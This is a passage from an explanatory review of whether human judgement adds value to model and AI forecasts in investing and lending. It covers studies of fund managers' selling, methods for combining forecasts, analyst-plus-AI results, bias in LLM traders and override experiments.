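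The researchers compared the later return of each stock a manager bought with the average return of the manager's existing holdings. They compared each stock sold with the average for the holdings the manager could have sold instead. These averages are what a manager would expect from choosing at random. Over the following year, the stocks that managers bought beat the average by about 1.2 percentage points. The stocks they sold also beat it, by about 0.8 points, so the managers would have done better to choose their sales at random.

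The buying result is hard to reconcile with the view that nobody can predict single stocks. But it is weak evidence for intuition, because managers usually researched purchases at length. Selling was closer to a snap decision. One manager called it "simply a cash raising exercise for the next buying idea".

Many managers appear to have used a shortcut. They were at least 50% more likely to sell the stocks with the best or worst recent returns than those with middling ones. Among the best and worst performers, they tended to sell positions they had never built up much, even when the original idea was still good. In periods when a manager relied most on extreme returns, their sales did almost 1.8 percentage points a year worse than random selling, but they did no worse in periods when the same manager relied on extreme returns least.

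The managers could sell well when they paid attention. When they sold a stock on the day the company announced its earnings, the sale did about 1.5 points better, by the same measure, than their other sales. The new information in an announcement could explain some of the improvement. But if it were the only cause, their purchases might also have improved on those days, and they did not.

Poor feedback probably helps these habits survive, because a manager can make hundreds of sales without learning from them. The loss from a bad sale is barely measurable in the first month and builds up over the year. Standard performance reports also make bad purchases easier to spot than bad sales, and one manager described deleting sold stocks from the research list.

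The sample probably overstates how well the average manager buys. These portfolios beat their benchmarks by about 2.6% a year, and institutions tend to hire managers with strong past returns. The poor selling is more striking because it comes from an unusually successful group.

### Trades a computer cannot predict

Another way to look for judgement is to remove the predictable part of a manager's trading. In *Mimicking Finance*, Cohen, Lu and Nguyen (2026) trained a neural network on the past trades of 1,706 US stock funds between 1990 and 2023, and on data about the stocks, the economy and the behaviour of similar funds. For each stock in a fund, the network predicted whether the manager would add to the position, reduce it or leave it roughly unchanged in the next quarter. It was right 71% of the time, compared with 52% for always guessing the fund's most common action.

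The 20% of managers who were hardest to predict beat similar funds by 0.36% over the following four quarters, while the 20% who were easiest to predict trailed them by 0.42%. Within funds, the stocks the network got wrong returned 7.98% a year, compared with 7.07% for the rest. Cohen told Advisor Perspectives (2026) that the trades the model cannot predict "are where genuine alpha lives".

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A manager who traded by flipping coins would be very hard to predict and would have no skill. The average gap between the two groups of managers was about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but chance could explain a great many of the individual trades.

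In *Discussion of Mimicking Finance*, which responds to an earlier draft, Reuter (2025) questioned whether unpredictable trades show effort or skill. They could instead reflect money flowing in and out of the fund, or a manager drifting into a different investing style. Cohen and colleagues found that funds with larger inflows, more turnover and bigger management teams were harder to predict. Their February 2026 version reports a gap of about 0.8% after adjusting for common factors such as company size and value, which makes style a less likely explanation but does not rule out flows.

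Another weakness of the comparison within funds is that it appears to count a stock's return the same way whether the manager bought or sold it. If a manager unexpectedly sold a stock that then soared, its return would raise the average for unpredictable trades, even though selling it was a mistake. This could matter, given the evidence on selling.

Even if the unpredictable trades contain skill, that skill may not be intuition. Someone who has learned to recognise a pattern should respond to it in much the same way each time, and a computer could learn that response from the record. Managers with longer tenures were easier to predict, so some of their intuition may be in the predictable 71% of trades.

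An experiment that Kahneman and Klein describe also points towards private information. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from 11 test scores, and fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements. The formulas nearly always diagnosed new patients more accurately than the clinicians they imitated, so the unpredictable part of the clinicians' judgement was mostly noise. The clinicians and formulas all used the same scores, but fund managers can gather extra information by visiting a factory or questioning a finance director. Cohen's network would class trades based on that information as unpredictable.

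*Beliefs That Predict Returns and Beliefs That Attract Flows* (Gao, Xiong and Yuan, 2026) found a similar split among Chinese fund managers. The managers' views on government policy predicted market returns. Their remaining optimism or pessimism strongly affected how much they invested in stocks but did not predict returns. A reviewer who disagrees with a model should therefore be able to name the information behind the disagreement.

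### An alarm or a reason to trade

The strongest argument for listening to intuition is that experts are often good at noticing when something does not fit. Kahneman and Klein distinguish this from knowing whether one's own judgement is correct, which even experts do badly. A reviewer can correctly notice that a model's recommendation is odd but still choose the wrong alternative.

Suppose a model suddenly recommends tripling a fund's holding in a dull utility company, and the manager feels something is wrong. An analyst checks the data and finds that the company has split each share into two. The price has halved, as it should, but the data supplier has not updated the number of shares, so the company looks half as expensive as it is. The manager's unease was useful because it led to an error the analyst could verify, even if the manager had no ability to predict the share price.

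If a manager's bad feeling about a trade only prompts a check, a false alarm takes an hour of an analyst's time. If the manager blocked the trade instead, each false alarm would cost whatever the model's forecast was worth. The manager's confidence would be a poor guide to when the feeling was wrong.

Demanding an explanation for every hunch could mean rejecting some that are sound. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who could detect dangerous infections in premature babies before blood tests did, but could not at first explain how. By interviewing them about specific cases, researchers identified the signs they had used, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. An investor's unexplained hunch could also rest on something real. But the nurses worked with valid cues and soon found out whether a baby was ill, whereas a stock picker may wait a year for an ambiguous answer. Traders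 who must act within seconds have no time to investigate their hunches, so a firm has to decide in advance, from their record, how far to rely on their judgement.

Investigation can go wrong too, because someone who looks long enough for a problem with a trade will usually find one, just as someone who looks for a theory to justify a backtest usually will. One remedy is to write down, before investigating, what would justify stopping the trade. Kahneman and Klein also recommend a *premortem*, in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and each member spends two minutes listing reasons why. For a proposed trade, the list might include a stale price, a pending takeover and a supplier about to go bankrupt, all of which an analyst can check. If none of them turns out to be true, the case for letting the trade go ahead is strong, even if the manager still has a bad feeling.

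## Do human and AI forecasts do better together than apart?

A reviewer's forecast may be worth using even when their bad feeling is no reason to block a trade. Averaging it with the model's forecast usually reduces error, as long as the two tend to be wrong about different things. In a large study of stock analysts, an algorithm combined the analysts' forecasts with an AI's, and the result was more accurate than the AI's forecast alone about 55% of the time. But people who combine forecasts in their heads often do worse than the AI alone.

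### The best weights

Suppose a model and a person both forecast a company's profit, and neither is too high or too low on average. Their typical errors, measured as standard deviations, are σ_m for the model and σ_h for the person, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. The combined error is smallest when the person's forecast gets this weight:

w = (σ_m² − ρσ_mσ_h) / (σ_m² + σ_h² − 2ρσ_mσ_h)

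The model's forecast gets the rest, 1 − w. The typical error of the combination, σ_c, then follows from:

σ_c² = σ_m²σ_h²(1 − ρ²) / (σ_m² + σ_h² − 2ρσ_mσ_h)

J. M. Bates and the economist Clive Granger published this result in 1969. The Black-Litterman model applies the same logic to a forecast and a market-implied return.

If the model's typical error is $10 million, the person's is $12 million and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the person's weight is (100 − 60) / (100 + 144 − 120), or about 32%. The combined error is about $9.3 million, which is 7% less than the model's. The table shows how quickly this gain disappears as the correlation rises.

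| Correlation between errors | Best weight on the person | Combined error ($ million) | Error with equal weights ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| 0.5 | 32% | 9.3 | 9.5 |
| 0.7 | 21% | 9.8 | 10.1 |
| 0.8 | 8% | 10.0 | 10.4 |
| 0.83 | 0% | 10.0 | 10.5 |

The person's weight reaches zero when the correlation equals σ_m/σ_h, which here is 10/12, or about 0.83. At that point the person's error is the model's error plus an unrelated one. At higher correlations the formula gives a negative weight, so the best forecast would move away from the person's opinion. Few firms would trust their estimates enough to do that, so it makes more sense to ignore the opinion.

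A useful forecast can still do harm if it gets too much weight. With a correlation of 0.5, combining the forecasts beats using the model alone only if the person's forecast gets less than about 65% of the weight, which is twice the best weight. A reviewer who replaces the model's forecast gives their own 100% of the weight, and the error rises to $12 million.

The firm has to estimate all these numbers from past forecasts. After 50 forecasts, a measured correlation of 0.5 could easily reflect a true value of 0.3 or 0.7, and the best weight on the human forecast would be 37% in the first case and 21% in the second. Small errors in the weights have little effect on accuracy. Equal weights are nearly as good as the best ones when the correlation is 0.5, though they do worse than the model alone when the correlation is above 0.65.

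### Stock analysts and an AI analyst

Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, tested the idea on stock analysts at brokerage firms, who publish 12-month forecasts of share prices. They built an "AI analyst" to make the same forecasts on the same dates, and compared the two sets of forecasts for 2001 to 2018.

An earlier draft with the same title, by Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2022), describes the method in detail. Whenever an analyst made a forecast, the AI made one using public information from up to the day before, including past returns, company accounts, industry and economic data, and the text of regulatory filings. It had no access to analysts' forecasts. The researchers trained it on the previous three years, going further back if those years included a falling market. The final model combined a neural network with two methods based on decision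 trees.

The AI was more accurate than the analyst in 54.5% of cases, according to Maryland Smith Research's *Why Man + Machine Adds Up to Better Stock Picks* (2024). This margin is less impressive because the researchers, who wanted a strong benchmark, kept improving the AI until they were confident that it beat analysts as a group. They also used machine learning to remove predictable biases, such as excessive optimism, from the analysts' forecasts. This raised the share of cases in which the analysts' forecasts beat the AI from 45.5% to 46.5%, so predictable bias accounted for only about a fifth of their shortfall.

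The researchers then added the analysts' forecasts to the AI's inputs and retrained it. Alpha Architect reports that the combined model was more accurate than the AI alone in 54.8% of cases. It beat the analysts in 57.8% of cases, the researchers reported in IR Magazine's *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023).

A win rate doesn't show how much smaller the errors became. If errors follow a bell curve, the combined forecast in the worked example, which cuts the typical error by 7%, would be closer to the actual result than the model's about 56% of the time. By the same calculation, a win rate of 54.8% corresponds to a cut of about 4%, a modest gain that could still be worth having across hundreds of stocks.

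The effect on extreme errors was larger. The draft counts an error as extreme if it is bigger than 90% of analysts' errors on the same company over the previous three years. In the published results, the combined model avoided about 90% of the analysts' extreme errors and 40% of the AI's. The second figure is the relevant one for a firm that already uses AI. Avoiding extreme errors could matter more to an investor than the average gain, because an optimiser puts the most money into the companies with the highest forecasts.

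Combining forecasts can also produce new extreme errors, but they appear to be rare. In the draft, the combined model made an extreme error in 1.3% of the cases where neither the analyst nor the AI had made one.

### Where analysts add something

Analysts were more likely to beat the AI on companies that were small, thinly traded, in financial distress or facing fast-changing competition. They also did better on companies with many intangible assets, such as research and know-how. The AI did better when a company published a lot of information. An analyst would therefore be more likely to beat the AI on a drug developer with one promising product and a respected research team than on a large bank that files thousands of pages a year.

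Maryland Smith Research reports that the combined model's advantage over the AI alone was largest at the kinds of company where analysts were better forecasters. But two results in the draft show that better forecasters don't always add more to the combined model. Analysts were more likely to be less accurate than the AI when a company published a great deal, but their forecasts improved the combined model as much there as elsewhere. Analysts at large brokerages were more accurate than those at small ones but contributed no more to the combination. Under the formula, a less accurate forecaster can deserve as much weight as a more accurate one if their errors have less in common with the AI's.

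The algorithm in this comparison learned from past results how far to rely on analysts, and its inputs also included their experience, the size of their firm and the recent consensus. No analyst saw a model's forecast or overruled it. The study therefore supports feeding people's forecasts into a model, but it does not show whether a manager should change the model's output afterwards.

Sean Cao, the lead author, told the university that the biggest lesson was how strong the outcome can be when people work with AI. A separate part of the study comes closer to testing that, by looking at what happened when new kinds of data, such as satellite images of shops' car parks, became available for some companies. Analysts who covered those companies caught up with the AI, but only if their employers had built up AI expertise. Better tools seem to have helped these analysts make their own forecasts,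 which is different from editing an AI's forecasts.

### What has changed since

The study's data end in 2018, and its AI was far less capable than current language models. In 2023, Cao and colleagues attributed the analysts' advantage with distressed companies to the AI's inability to reason and to learn from rare events. That advantage has probably shrunk, because current language models can work through a struggling company's loan agreement and estimate whether the company will break the terms, even if they have seen few such cases.

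Language models may also make errors more like an analyst's, because they can process the earnings calls and news articles that analysts follow. The older AI worked mostly from numbers. Both changes would reduce the weight that an analyst's forecast deserves.

Newer research on conventional machine learning still finds a role for analysts. Terry College of Business' *Can AI beat your analyst?* describes a study in which John Campbell, Harrison Ham, Zhongjin Lu and Katherine Wood trained 3,024 versions of a machine-learning model to forecast company earnings. About 80% failed to beat analysts. The successful versions generally started from an analyst's forecast and corrected it for bias. Lu said that a model without an analyst's forecast as an input performed worse than the analyst.

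The correction helped most at small companies that few analysts cover. This can be consistent with Cao's finding that analysts do best at small companies, because the only analyst covering a company may have both knowledge that no database contains and biases that no colleague has challenged. A model that starts from the analyst's forecast can keep the knowledge and remove some of the bias.

Testing forecasts on earnings also favours analysts. Managers have some discretion over reported profit and often try to meet analysts' forecasts, which makes those forecasts partly self-fulfilling. The 2022 draft gives this as its reason for studying share prices instead. The best of the 3,024 versions may also have done well partly by luck.

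The best combination of Bridgewater's language-model forecaster and prediction-market prices gave the forecaster about a third of the weight. But those prices pool many people's judgements, so the result doesn't show how much weight a single analyst should get.

### When adding analysts hurt

Caner and colleagues, by contrast, found that the best Sharpe ratio between October 2021 and April 2024 fell from 1.09 to 0.11 when they added analysts' recommendations to their two AI screening agents. They blame emotional and behavioural biases, and suggest that analysts may have overreacted in volatile markets.

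The two headline figures come from different ways of setting portfolio weights, because the researchers tried 18 combinations of method and objective, with and without analysts, and reported the best of each. A fairer comparison uses all 18:

| Sharpe ratio, October 2021 to April 2024 | AI agents only | AI agents and analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the 18 combinations | 1.09 | 0.11 |
| The combination that was best without analysts | 1.09 | −0.24 |
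| Median of the 18 combinations | 0.69 | −0.32 |

Adding analysts lowered the ratio in 17 of the 18, so choosing the best one in hindsight does not explain the fall. But the 17 results are not independent, because they all come from the same stocks in the same months.

The period was also only 31 months, and a Sharpe ratio measured over that time has a standard error of about 0.6. If the returns with and without analysts were unrelated, the difference between the two ratios would have a standard error of about 0.9, so a fall of 0.98 could easily be chance. The standard error would be smaller if the two portfolios tended to move together. When Caner and colleagues compared their best AI portfolio with one that held every S&P 500 stock in equal amounts, a gap of similar size had a p-value of 0.067, before any adjustment for having picked the best of 18.

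The results were even noisier because the portfolios were small, with the AI agents sometimes selecting as few as two stocks. Their best portfolio returned 37% a year with a volatility of 34%, so a few stocks could have produced much of that return. With analysts added, the same method lost 4% a year with a volatility of 17%.

The rule for combining the signals may matter most. The two AI agents had to agree on a stock, but once analysts joined as a third member, any two of the three were enough. Analysts could therefore add stocks that one agent had picked but couldn't remove any that both had picked, except that a different rule applied in months when the two agents agreed on nothing. A human reviewer at an investment firm can usually veto stocks but not add them.

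The analysts' signal was crude as well. The researchers added up each stock's recommendations, with more weight on recent ones, and treated a large change in the total as a signal, with a rise meaning "sell". A total, unlike an average, also rises when more analysts publish, so unless the researchers adjusted for this, a month with many new "buy" ratings could have counted as a reason to sell. The optimiser then received the "buy" and "sell" stocks as a single pool. In the best AI portfolio, it set weights using only the stocks' past risk, so an analyst's forecast for a share had no direct effect on how much of it the fund held.

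A second test, which covered only November 2023 to April 2024 and used a newer language model, gave different results. Analysts' recommendations alone produced a best Sharpe ratio of 3.54, against 2.09 for the S&P 500 and 1.16 for the AI agent that screened company fundamentals. Adding analysts' recommendations to that agent raised its best ratio to 2.76, but adding them to both agents cut the best ratio from 8.16 to 1.42. Six months of returns is too short a period to be conclusive, and a ratio of 8 is unlikely to last, but the different results are a reason not to treat the longer test as conclusive evidence about analysts.

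Cao's study deserves more weight because it covers 18 years and thousands of companies. The two results are compatible because Cao's algorithm learned how much to rely on analysts, while Caner's voting rule counted them equally with each AI agent. Caner's stocks also all came from the S&P 500, whose members are the large, heavily traded companies where analysts can add least.

### When a person does the combining

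At most investment firms, a manager sees the model's forecast and decides how much weight to give it, rather than leaving that to an algorithm. A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions. When people were more accurate than the AI on their own, the combination tended to do better than either.

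Most of those experiments were not about investing, and they used AI systems from 2023 or earlier. The pattern suggests that as AI becomes more accurate than people at more tasks, combining the two would more often give worse results than using AI alone, unless people also get better at using its advice.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, offer an explanation for such losses. In their model a person has some information, H, and receives a recommendation, A, from an AI system. The value of any information, v, is how much it would reduce the expected cost of mistakes if someone used it perfectly. What the AI can add to the person's knowledge is then:

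v(A | H) = v(H, A) − v(H)

People do not use information perfectly, so the actual benefit of the advice is v(A | H) minus a penalty for misusing it. If the penalty is larger than v(A | H), the person would have done better without the advice.

The misuse they study is *correlation neglect*, which means treating two pieces of evidence as independent when they partly rest on the same facts. Suppose the consensus forecast for a retailer's sales growth is 5%, and the company's latest earnings call points to 9%. If the two are equally reliable, the best forecast is their average, 7%. An AI system using the same two sources also forecasts 7%. An analyst who takes the AI's forecast as independent confirmation counts the call twice and forecasts about 7.7%.

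Over many such companies, double counting would raise the analyst's average squared error by 11%. To offset this, the AI's forecast would have to include new evidence about a quarter as informative as the call. If the new evidence were as informative as the call, the advice would cut the analyst's squared error by 25%. Using the AI's forecast unchanged would cut it by 33%, because in this example the analyst has no information that the AI lacks.

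The best arrangement in Amin and colleagues' model depends on how capable the AI is and on how much of its information the person already has:

| Overlap in information | Weak AI | Stronger AI | Very strong AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Person with AI advice | Person with AI advice | AI alone |
| Intermediate | Person alone | Person with AI advice | AI alone |
| High | Person alone | Person alone or AI alone | AI alone |

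Amin and colleagues show that if an AI draws on a fixed pool of sources, the overlap between its information and its user's stays roughly constant as the AI becomes more capable. An investment firm can change the overlap by changing the pool. Licensing card-payment data that its analysts never see would reduce the overlap, while adding transcripts of calls they already listen to would increase it.

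The last column of the table depends on people never learning to allow for the overlap. If they did learn, AI advice could not make their decisions worse, and a person with private information could keep contributing. The model also covers only the quality of decisions, not whether a firm needs someone who is accountable to clients.

There is some evidence that people make this mistake. Amin and colleagues cite laboratory experiments by Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann, as well as a study in which AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse in some cases.

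A reviewer can guard against double counting by finding out which sources the model used. If the model processed the earnings call, the call's optimistic tone is no reason to raise the forecast. A conversation with a supplier that morning might be a reason to raise it, since the model could not have included it.

### Shared biases

People and models can also make the same errors without sharing any facts, if they misinterpret evidence in the same way. Language models learn from text that people wrote, including much commentary about markets. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) tested whether the models also trade like people. It cites earlier studies, including Bini et al. (2025), that found individual biases in language models, such as expecting recent trends to continue.

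Ouyang and Sui built a simulated market for one share and ran it with agents based on 14 language models. Some markets contained 20 copies of the same model, and others had 24 agents divided between two models. Each agent began with 100 units of cash, which earned 5% interest per period, and four shares. A share paid a dividend of either 0.4 or 1.0 per period with equal probability, 0.7 on average, and the organisers bought back all shares at a fixed price after 20 periods. The fair value was therefore constant:

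0.7 / 0.05 = 14

Any price well above 14 was a bubble. In each period the agents wrote down their plans, forecast future prices and placed orders.

The agents tended to sell shares that had gained value and keep those that had lost it (the *disposition effect*), and they based their price forecasts too heavily on recent returns. Human investors commonly make both mistakes. During bubbles, the agents' written plans included chasing rising prices and riding the bubble. The agents traded closely in line with their stated expectations, whereas surveys show that private investors' trades are only loosely related to theirs.

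No humans took part in these markets, so the experiment did not measure how closely a model's errors match a manager's. It does give a reason to expect their errors to be more correlated than those of a manager and a purely numerical model. In the worked example, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the best weight for the person's forecast from 32% to 8% and removes almost all of the gain from combining the two forecasts.

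A bias in the same direction is worse, because the formula assumes that neither forecast is too high or too low on average. If a manager and a language model both predict that a boom will continue, and overestimate a company's profit by $5 million on average, any weighted average of their forecasts will also be $5 million too high on average. The manager may also become more confident because the two forecasts agree.

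Instructions can change a language model's biases, at least in the simulated market. Ouyang and Sui shrank the bubbles with prompts that discouraged particular biases and enlarged them with prompts that encouraged those biases. A firm could try similar instructions on its own forecasting model, then compare the new forecasts with results to see whether the model's errors had become smaller and less like those of the firm's staff.

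## What happens to returns when people can override the model?

Overrides can improve results when the person has relevant information the model lacks, but the best evidence for this comes from lending. In one large experiment, lenders who were given more freedom to depart from a credit model had fewer late payments on their loans, and most of the improvement came from companies that disclosed very little about themselves. The evidence from investing is weaker and gives little sign that overrides raise returns.

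A person who can override a model can ignore it entirely, unlike an algorithm that averages two forecasts. To measure how overrides affect returns, researchers need to compare people's actual returns with what the same people would have earned by following the same model's recommendations unchanged, and few studies come close to doing this.

### Lenders who could adjust the model

The strongest test randomly gave some lenders more freedom to override the model. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, studied 428 companies that offered trade credit, meaning they let business customers pay later. The companies subscribed to Credit2B, a service whose neural network scores each customer's chance of paying on time and recommends a credit limit. Many had internal rules that restricted departures from the recommendation.

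At the end of November 2018, about half of the lenders got an on-screen slider for raising or lowering the model's recommended limit. The instructions were to use it to apply their expertise and private information. The adjusted limit appeared in the credit report, so a lender could depart from the model and still have the document its approval process required. Neither group of lenders knew about the experiment.

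Lenders with the slider moved further from the model's recommendations, by 18% more than the control group. Their total lending did not change detectably. They made many small cuts and fewer large increases, and moved credit towards customers with lower scores. If their changes had been random, late payments should have risen. Instead, over the next two months, the share of credit that customers failed to pay on time fell by 13% more than in the control group. The effect depended on the customer:

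| Customers | Payment record of lenders with the slider, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Private companies without social media accounts | Better |
| Private companies with social media accounts | No detectable difference |
| Public companies | No detectable difference |
| Companies with an above-median number of lenders | Worse |

Private information probably explains the gain. When lenders departed a long way from the model, they were more likely to have recorded a comment about the customer in the previous year. In one comment, a customer promised to pay eventually because the lender had offered generous terms from the start. A neural network trained on accounts and payment records would not have had that information.

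The worse result for customers with many lenders may have been deliberate. Total orders grew by 68% more at companies with the slider, and Costello and colleagues suggest that these companies accepted later payment in return for sales. The order figures were totals for each lender, so they can't show whether the extra sales came from the customers who paid late. The experiment did not measure profit either, so it is unclear whether the extra sales made up for the later payment.

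The test lasted only two months. The average loan differed from the recommended limit by 62%, and lenders without the slider could still depart somewhat from the model, so the experiment compared more freedom with less. The researchers did not register their choice of customer groups in advance, although earlier theories of lending had suggested most of them. Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board. A journal published the study in 2020 as *Machine plus man*. *Technology is changing lending* (Sutherland, 2021) describes the same pattern of fewer late payments and more orders in the published version.

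Fund managers would find it harder than lenders to gain from private information. A lender may use what a customer says in confidence, but a manager who trades on important unpublished information from a company may be breaking the law. A lender also benefits from knowing that a customer is sound, whereas a shareholder benefits only if the company is sounder than its share price implies. The finding most likely to apply to investing is that overrides helped where public data were scarce. Cao and colleagues similarly found that analysts did best against an AI on small companies, so an override would probably be more useful for a tiny manufacturer than for Microsoft.

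### When private information is not enough

People do not always do better than a model when data is thin or cases are difficult. *Rise of the Machines* describes a randomised experiment in car loans, in which an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit than human underwriters and had 6.8% fewer defaults. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the underwriters did much worse on risky and complicated ones. The experiment did not let people override the algorithm, so it shows only that people can be worse at the cases where they might seem most useful.

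Incentives may explain part of the difference. The gap in the car-loan experiment was larger where underwriters had more reason to put their own interests first. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found something similar at a Chinese company that lends to small businesses, where loan officers make the final decision after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers added more profit when they used *soft information* (knowledge that is hard to record as data, such as an impression of how reliable the owner is) and less when their interests conflicted with the company's.

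According to *The value of Man in AI and Man*, a set of slides on the same research, the company relied on people alone until 2020 and on AI alone from 2021 to mid-2023, and has used both since then. A comparison of profits across those periods would also reflect changes in the Chinese economy, so the differences between loans are more informative.

How people approach the recommendation may matter too. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) reports a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers decided more accurately when encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically.

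### Bankers with the final say

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether bankers improved AI investment advice at a large German savings bank in 2021. The advice was about personal loans, which the bank was considering offering to its customers as investments. The researchers trained a neural network on about a million past loans to predict which borrowers would default, and it was right for 73% of loans outside its training data.

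Twenty-seven bankers each judged ten loans, first alone and then after seeing the AI's risk rating. They received a small payment for accurate advice. Their final advice on whether to invest differed from the AI's in 30% of cases. On average it was 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, but this gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.23).

These figures give a rough idea of how good the bankers' changes were. A loan either defaults or does not, so whenever the banker and the AI disagreed, exactly one of them was right. Let h be the share of all cases in which only the banker was right, and a the share in which only the AI was right. Then:

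h + a = 0.30

h − a = −0.03

This gives h = 0.135 and a = 0.165, so the bankers were right in about 45% of the disagreements. Yang and colleagues conclude that giving bankers the final say did not make the advice worse. But the study had only 27 bankers, so its data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 2.

The bankers had little chance to do better, because they saw the same seven facts about each loan as the network did, such as the borrower's income and the purpose of the loan, and never met the borrowers. The lenders in the trade credit experiment, by contrast, had dealt with many of their customers for years. The bankers also saw the AI's risk rating but not its recommendation, so their task differed slightly from approving or blocking a proposed trade.

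The bankers' involvement had a much clearer effect on customers. The researchers let 130 of them invest €100 in each of ten loans, and a lottery decided whose choices would be paid out. Each customer decided once without advice and once with it. Those who learned that a banker had worked with the AI followed the advice 15.5 percentage points more often than those who received advice from the AI alone. The effect was about 21 points for riskier loans and was not statistically significant for safer ones.

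Both versions of the advice were right about seven of the ten loans, so better advice can't explain this. In an online follow-up, people received identical advice with the same stated accuracy, and again followed it more when a banker had taken part. The banker's involvement seems to have made them more comfortable with the advice without making them think it was more accurate.

Customers gained by following the advice here because most of it was right. Yang and colleagues estimate that a banker's involvement raised customers' payoffs by 45%, but this comes from a regression on the logarithm of the payoff, which gives very heavy weight to near-total losses, so it does not mean that customers ended up with 45% more money. They also warn that if the AI had been unreliable, the same trust would have hurt customers. A manager's signature on a faulty model's portfolio could do similar harm if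 clients or an investment committee treat the signature as evidence of quality.

### Clients who chose from a formula's list

A comparison from the stock market suggests that overrides lower returns. The fund manager Joel Greenblatt devised a "magic formula" that ranks companies by their return on capital and by their profits relative to their price. His firm, Formula Investing, offered clients two kinds of account. In one, the firm bought the top-ranked stocks at set times without using judgement. In the other, clients picked from the same list and decided when to trade.

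*Why Retail Investors Find it Tough to Beat the Market* (Greenblatt, 2012) reports the returns over the first two years. That period ran from May 2009 to April 2011, according to *Why thinking by numbers trumps intuition in investing* in The Irish Times.

| Investment | Two-year return |
|---|---|
| Accounts run by the formula | 84.1% |
| S&P 500 | 62.7% |
| Accounts run by clients | 59.4% |

Greenblatt thinks clients avoided some of the biggest winners because they had read bad news about those companies, and that news was often why the shares were cheap. Many also sold after the formula or the market had done badly, held the money in cash, and bought more after good periods. The best-performing client account belonged to someone who bought stocks from the list at the start and never traded again.

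The comparison has a serious weakness because clients chose their own type of account. More than 90% let the formula run everything. The rest may have been more confident, more interested in trading or more nervous about losses, and might have earned less with any strategy. A fair test would have assigned clients to the two account types at random.

The period also makes holding cash look especially bad. It began two months after the stock market reached its low in the financial crisis, and prices rose strongly for most of the next two years. In a falling market, holding cash would have reduced clients' losses. A client who held the same stocks as the formula accounts but kept a quarter of the money in cash throughout would have earned about 59%, the same as the average client account. Holding cash could therefore explain the whole gap, even if clients made no mistakes in choosing stocks.

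The formula's own success is also doubtful. LeCompte's *Does the Magic Formula Produce Enchanting Returns?* compared the formula accounts with two index funds over almost the same period. One fund held the S&P 500 companies in equal amounts and the other held small companies, so both resembled the formula's portfolio more than the ordinary S&P 500 did. The formula did not materially beat either fund, and its small lead came entirely from the first month. If clients were slower than the firm to buy their first stocks, they would have missed some of that month's gain.

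Greenblatt's firm sold the formula accounts, so it had a reason to publicise the result. The behaviour Greenblatt describes is still plausible, and professionals can make the same mistake. The Irish Times recounts how the market strategist James Montier built a model for dividing money between types of asset. It worked well while its output matched Montier's pessimism. When the output became optimistic, Montier overrode the model and then did worse than it for about 18 months. Montier argues that people who override a model usually do worse than the model alone, but one strategist's experience can't show how often that happens.

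### Hedge funds run by people and by rules

A much larger study, *Man vs. Machine* (Harvey, Rattray and colleagues, 2017), found little difference between funds run by people and funds run by rules. It analysed a database of 9,137 hedge funds from 1996 to 2014. *Systematic* funds follow rules that a computer carries out, with little or no daily intervention. In *discretionary* funds, managers make the day-to-day decisions. The study covered equity funds, which trade shares, and macro funds, which bet on broad movements in markets such as currencies and bonds.

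All the returns are annual and after fees, and alpha is adjusted for common factors such as the stock market and momentum.

| | Systematic macro | Discretionary macro | Systematic equity | Discretionary equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return above the risk-free rate | 5.0% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.1% |
| Alpha | 4.9% | 1.6% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Volatility of the adjusted return | 10.9% | 5.1% | 3.2% | 4.8% |
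| Alpha divided by that volatility | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Systematic funds earned slightly more alpha per unit of risk in both groups. The difference in alpha between the two kinds of macro fund was not statistically significant by the usual standard (t = 1.66), though it looks large. Funds within the same category differed even more. Depending on the category, alpha at the 75th percentile was 5.9 to 10.5 percentage points higher than at the 25th.

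These results undermine the belief that rule-based funds must do worse, but they are weak evidence about overrides. If the manager of a systematic fund halves its positions in a crisis, the fund still counts as systematic, and its returns include the effect of that decision. A discretionary manager may follow a model's ranking closely on most days. The two groups also differ in their staff, data, fees and markets, any of which could hide the effect of human judgement.

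Even the categories are approximate. Harvey and colleagues classified a fund as systematic if its description contained any of the strings "algorithm", "approx", "computer", "model", "statistical" or "system". They chose these strings by analysing macro funds that the database had already sorted. A traditional stock picker whose description mentioned looking for companies with good "business models" would count as systematic.

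All four authors had worked for or advised Man Group, which sells systematic funds, but they do not conclude that systematic funds are better. They expected the distinction between systematic and discretionary funds to blur as discretionary managers adopted machine learning. Their data end in 2014, well before firms began using language models.

### August 2007

The losses of August 2007 show how an override can be sensible and still cost money. Many quantitative hedge funds held *market-neutral* portfolios, in which purchases and short sales of equal value are meant to cancel out overall market movements. Several of these funds suffered extreme losses between 7 and 9 August, although there was little sign of trouble elsewhere on the first two days. Many reduced their positions, so they gained less when prices rebounded sharply on 10 August.

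In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) had no access to the funds' records, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind. Each day it bought the stocks that had done worst the day before and sold short those that had done best. They assumed the fund borrowed enough to hold $4 of purchases and $4 of short sales for every $1 of its own money.

| Date | Simulated return |
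|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 August | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 August | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 August | +23.67% |

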